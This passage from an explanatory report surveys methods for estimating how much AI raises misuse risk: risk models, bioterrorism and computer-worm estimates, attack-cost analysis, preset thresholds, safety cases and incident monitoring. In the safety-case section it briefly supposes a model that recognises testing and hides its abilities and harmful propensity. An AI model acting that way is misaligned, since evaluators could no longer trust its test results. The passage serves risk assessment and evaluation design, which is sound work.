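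average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 2 to 78, the average is 20. If a simulated expert's estimate is that AI raises the most likely number to 12, with a narrow range of 8 to 16, the average falls to 12.

These models still include uplift as the change in the chance of success. Murray and colleagues call this "efficacy uplift" and call the change in the number of attacks "volume uplift". If AI raised all four quantities by half, the uplift ratio in a human trial would be 1.5, but annual harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). No single quantity drove the increase across the nine scenarios, so on these estimates a trial that measured only success rates would miss much of it.

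The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defences stay the same, so they do not estimate net uplift. They also need a baseline. If no amateur has ever attacked a nuclear facility, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and experts have little evidence for estimating how many there would be with AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

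Asking experts directly how much damage to expect might be more accurate. They could allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as more criminals taking up ransomware as it becomes more profitable, or victims spending more on defence as losses grow. But when a model estimates each quantity separately, anyone who disputes the total can see which number they disagree with. That is a strong reason to publish such models, though their totals may still be wrong.

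A biological version shows how a trial result could become an estimate of deaths. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered attacks by individuals or very small groups. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, Righetti estimates that the chance of such an attack causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five skilled forecasters, gave a median of 0.6%.

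Only part of that increase comes from greater skill. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of able graduates who try to make a virus in a given year. Trials that assign participants a goal cannot detect this effect.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* used expert estimates in a similar way. The median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when experts assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most.

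### The cost of an attack

Google's safety policy once set its hacking threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost or resources needed for an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) described how Google DeepMind might measure such a cut. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven common types of attack. They then looked for the bottleneck stages in each type, selected tests aimed at those stages, and proposed combining the results into a "cost differential score".

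To find the bottlenecks, they asked ten security experts at Google what a typical colleague would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. They priced labour at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that took at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck. Weaponization, which means preparing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance averaged 19%. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks, or 2.2 times as many if reconnaissance were also free.

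This method suits agents that work alone, because their work has a price and the test needs no volunteers. An expert at $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, so an intrusion that took the expert ten days would cost about $20,000 in labour. If an agent did it for $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the labour cost would fall by about 99%.

However, one case can distort the averages. The final stage of an attack cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The baseline is also what the work would cost a professional, whereas a beginner might never finish it at any cost. Even an exact figure for the saving would not show how many more people would attack at the lower price. The cost score itself also remains a proposal, because the team at Google DeepMind reported only that a now obsolete model solved 11 of 50 challenges.

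### A threshold fixed in advance

Even with risk models and cost estimates, someone must decide how large a change matters. Gupta and colleagues wanted to make that decision before seeing any results, and tested their rule on 527 people who wrote attack plans in the four CBRN domains. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with AI on the second. Another used only the search engine, and a third had AI from the start. Comparing the groups separates "generative uplift", the gain from writing a plan with AI, from "revisionist uplift", the gain from using AI to improve an existing one.

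For generative uplift, they used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the plans by score and calculates how often chance alone would put the AI-assisted plans at least that high. For revisionist uplift, they used the signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each person's score by size and compares the rises with the falls. Neither test requires scores to follow a bell curve.

Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure, both kinds of uplift are statistically significant and each is at least 10% of the measure's range. The significance tests use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Without it, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

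Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks. Suppose AI raised scores by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and researchers compared 45 AI-assisted plans with 90 others, about the numbers in each domain of this study. They would have a 78% chance of detecting the effect with one comparison, but only about 47% after correcting for ten. Requiring the revised plans to pass as well lowers the chance further. Missing an effect before a release could put a dangerous model on the market, which is worse than the extra testing that follows a false alarm. That is a reason to publish both corrected and uncorrected results, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

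The 10% rule also has a weakness. When applied to probabilities, it requires a rise of ten percentage points, so a model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9% would not meet it.

A separate test of reliability compares the plans' estimated chances of success with past attempts. Of 89 known biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 led to its use and none caused 100 casualties. Four caused at least ten, so Gupta and colleagues set the limit for mass casualties at 4%. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average chance of 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations gave them 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which kept biology below the limit. That choice has some justification, since an attack needs both sound science and competent execution, but averaging the two panels would have given a figure well above 4%.

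Writing down the rule lets outsiders see and dispute such judgements, though it does not remove them. It also lets a company retest a model against the same rule. After the model crossed the line for radiological weapons, Amazon changed its training and content filters, and the model did not cross the line in a repeat test. Nobody carried out the plans, so it remains unknown whether better scores mean better attacks.

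### Forecasting uplift from test scores

The threshold study took 527 volunteers and dozens of expert graders, which no company could repeat for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting the uplift ratio from automated tests, using an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Researchers would use past human trials to estimate each β, the weight on a test, and would use different tests for biology and hacking. They would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast exceeded a preset threshold. Suppose past trials gave a U of 1.5 for models scoring 40% on a biology test, and U rose by 0.2 for every additional ten points. The forecast for a new model scoring 70% would be 2.1, so a company with a threshold of 2 would run a human trial.

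Nobody has enough data to fit this equation well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations, which together provide only nine uplift ratios, all from biology. The ratios also vary for the same model, which limits how precise any forecast can be. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one evaluation and 1.5 in another, although both involved planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

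The forecast also cannot rise once a model has a perfect score, which caps it at 2.7 in the example. The risk models of Murray and colleagues have the same limitation, because their estimates stop at the hardest task in the tests. Forecasting is therefore most useful for minor updates to a model that people have already studied, and least useful after a large jump in ability.

### Absolute limits and safety cases

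Another option is to drop the comparison and set an absolute limit. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, for example, depends on what a model can do, regardless of what people could do before. Such a limit stays the same when the baseline changes, and it still works for harms such as autonomous replication, where the baseline is zero by definition.

A limit on risk differs from a limit on capability because it takes safeguards into account. The American nuclear regulator, for example, uses a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, which a plant can meet through better design or better safeguards. A limit on capability includes no estimate of how likely harm is, and Murray and colleagues object that it cannot show whether safeguards have reduced the danger enough.

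A safety case, which is meant to fill that gap, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer would start with a claim, for example that releasing a model will not lead to a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage. It would then divide this into smaller claims about what the model can do, what it tends to do and the safeguards around it, and give evidence for each. An uplift study could support one of these claims, but a safety case doesn't have to specify a threat actor or include a control group.

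The way the claims combine matters as much as the tests. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of three independent claims. If the model is safe only when all three are true, the developer can be 86% sure that it is safe. If any one of them is enough, the developer can be more than 99.9% sure. But the claims may not be independent. A model that recognises when it is being tested could hide both its ability and its propensity to cause harm, which would undermine two claims.

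Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind list safety cases among the company's ways of judging its safeguards, and cite a template for arguing that a model can't do serious harm by hacking. That is the simplest argument to make, but it fails as models improve. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer make it for Astra. Once a developer can't argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, its safety case has to rely on the model's propensity to cause harm and on safeguards.

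A safety case can also omit a danger that nobody thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the tools and systems connected to them. Another problem is that the developer usually writes the safety case. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. Outside reviewers with access to the evidence would reduce the risk of a similar assumption undermining safety cases for AI.

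### Monitoring real incidents

All these methods predict harm, and only records of real incidents can show whether the predictions were right. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware losses by ten and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong.

Smaller effects would be hard to detect. Murray and colleagues cite surveys in which the average cost of recovering from ransomware, for firms with revenue below $10 million, rose from $160,000 to $1.2 million in one year. With changes that large, a doubling caused by AI could go unnoticed. Records of attacks are also incomplete, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Even a complete record would not show what an attacker could have done without AI, which was the difficulty with the 2025 espionage campaign.

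Aguirre and colleagues want AI companies and security analysts to build a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. The database could show, for example, whether certain attacks become rarer after a company bans a group of accounts, but it would miss most use of open-weight models.

Waiting for incidents is a dangerous and ineffective way to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. If the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker had risen to 1%, as in Righetti's example, a decade would still pass without one about 90% of the time. Near misses are more informative. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, revealed behaviour that no uplift trial could have measured.

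### The case for more and better uplift studies

Most of these alternatives need uplift data. Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement about success rates because they lacked trials, and they say that controlled studies would ideally measure such rates directly. Righetti's calculation starts from the result of a hypothetical trial, and a forecast from test scores depends on the quality of the trials used to fit it.

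Aguirre and colleagues recommend that evaluators make studies of people working with AI a standard part of testing for hacking, and that researchers agree on common uplift benchmarks. They also recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They also suggest that government AI safety institutes could register study plans securely and pool results across companies.

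The main benefit of common tasks would be larger samples, since several teams could combine their results. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the 2025 laboratory trial, researchers would need about 525 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is nearly seven times as many people as the trial had, and the trial cost $1.9 million, so no single team is likely to pay for it. Teams might also share a control group, because people's performance in biology without AI changes slowly.

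Safe tasks would have to be good substitutes for the harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and the expertise they need, then checking whether results on a safe task predict results on similar ones. They suggest that the safe task should explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results.

More trials cannot cover every case, because researchers cannot recruit a foreign intelligence service or test a model that does not exist yet. AI agents now finish many hacking tasks without human help, so a standard set of challenges could be obsolete before a trial ended. Larger trials are most justified in biology, where people still do much of the work, and in persuasion, where the outcome measured is people's response. The table gives the most suitable combination for each risk.

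| Risk | Main method | Useful addition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Risk model based on human trials | Threshold fixed in advance | Attacks are too rare to count |
| Cyberattack | Cost analysis, with agents tested alone | Incident monitoring | Attacks are frequent, and agents need little help |
| Persuasion | Trials against human persuaders | Monitoring of real campaigns | Trials measure effect but not reach |
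| Autonomous replication | Absolute limit and safety case | Records of near misses | The baseline is zero |
| AI research | Monitoring the pace of progress | Trials with the developer's staff | The harm depends on overall speed |
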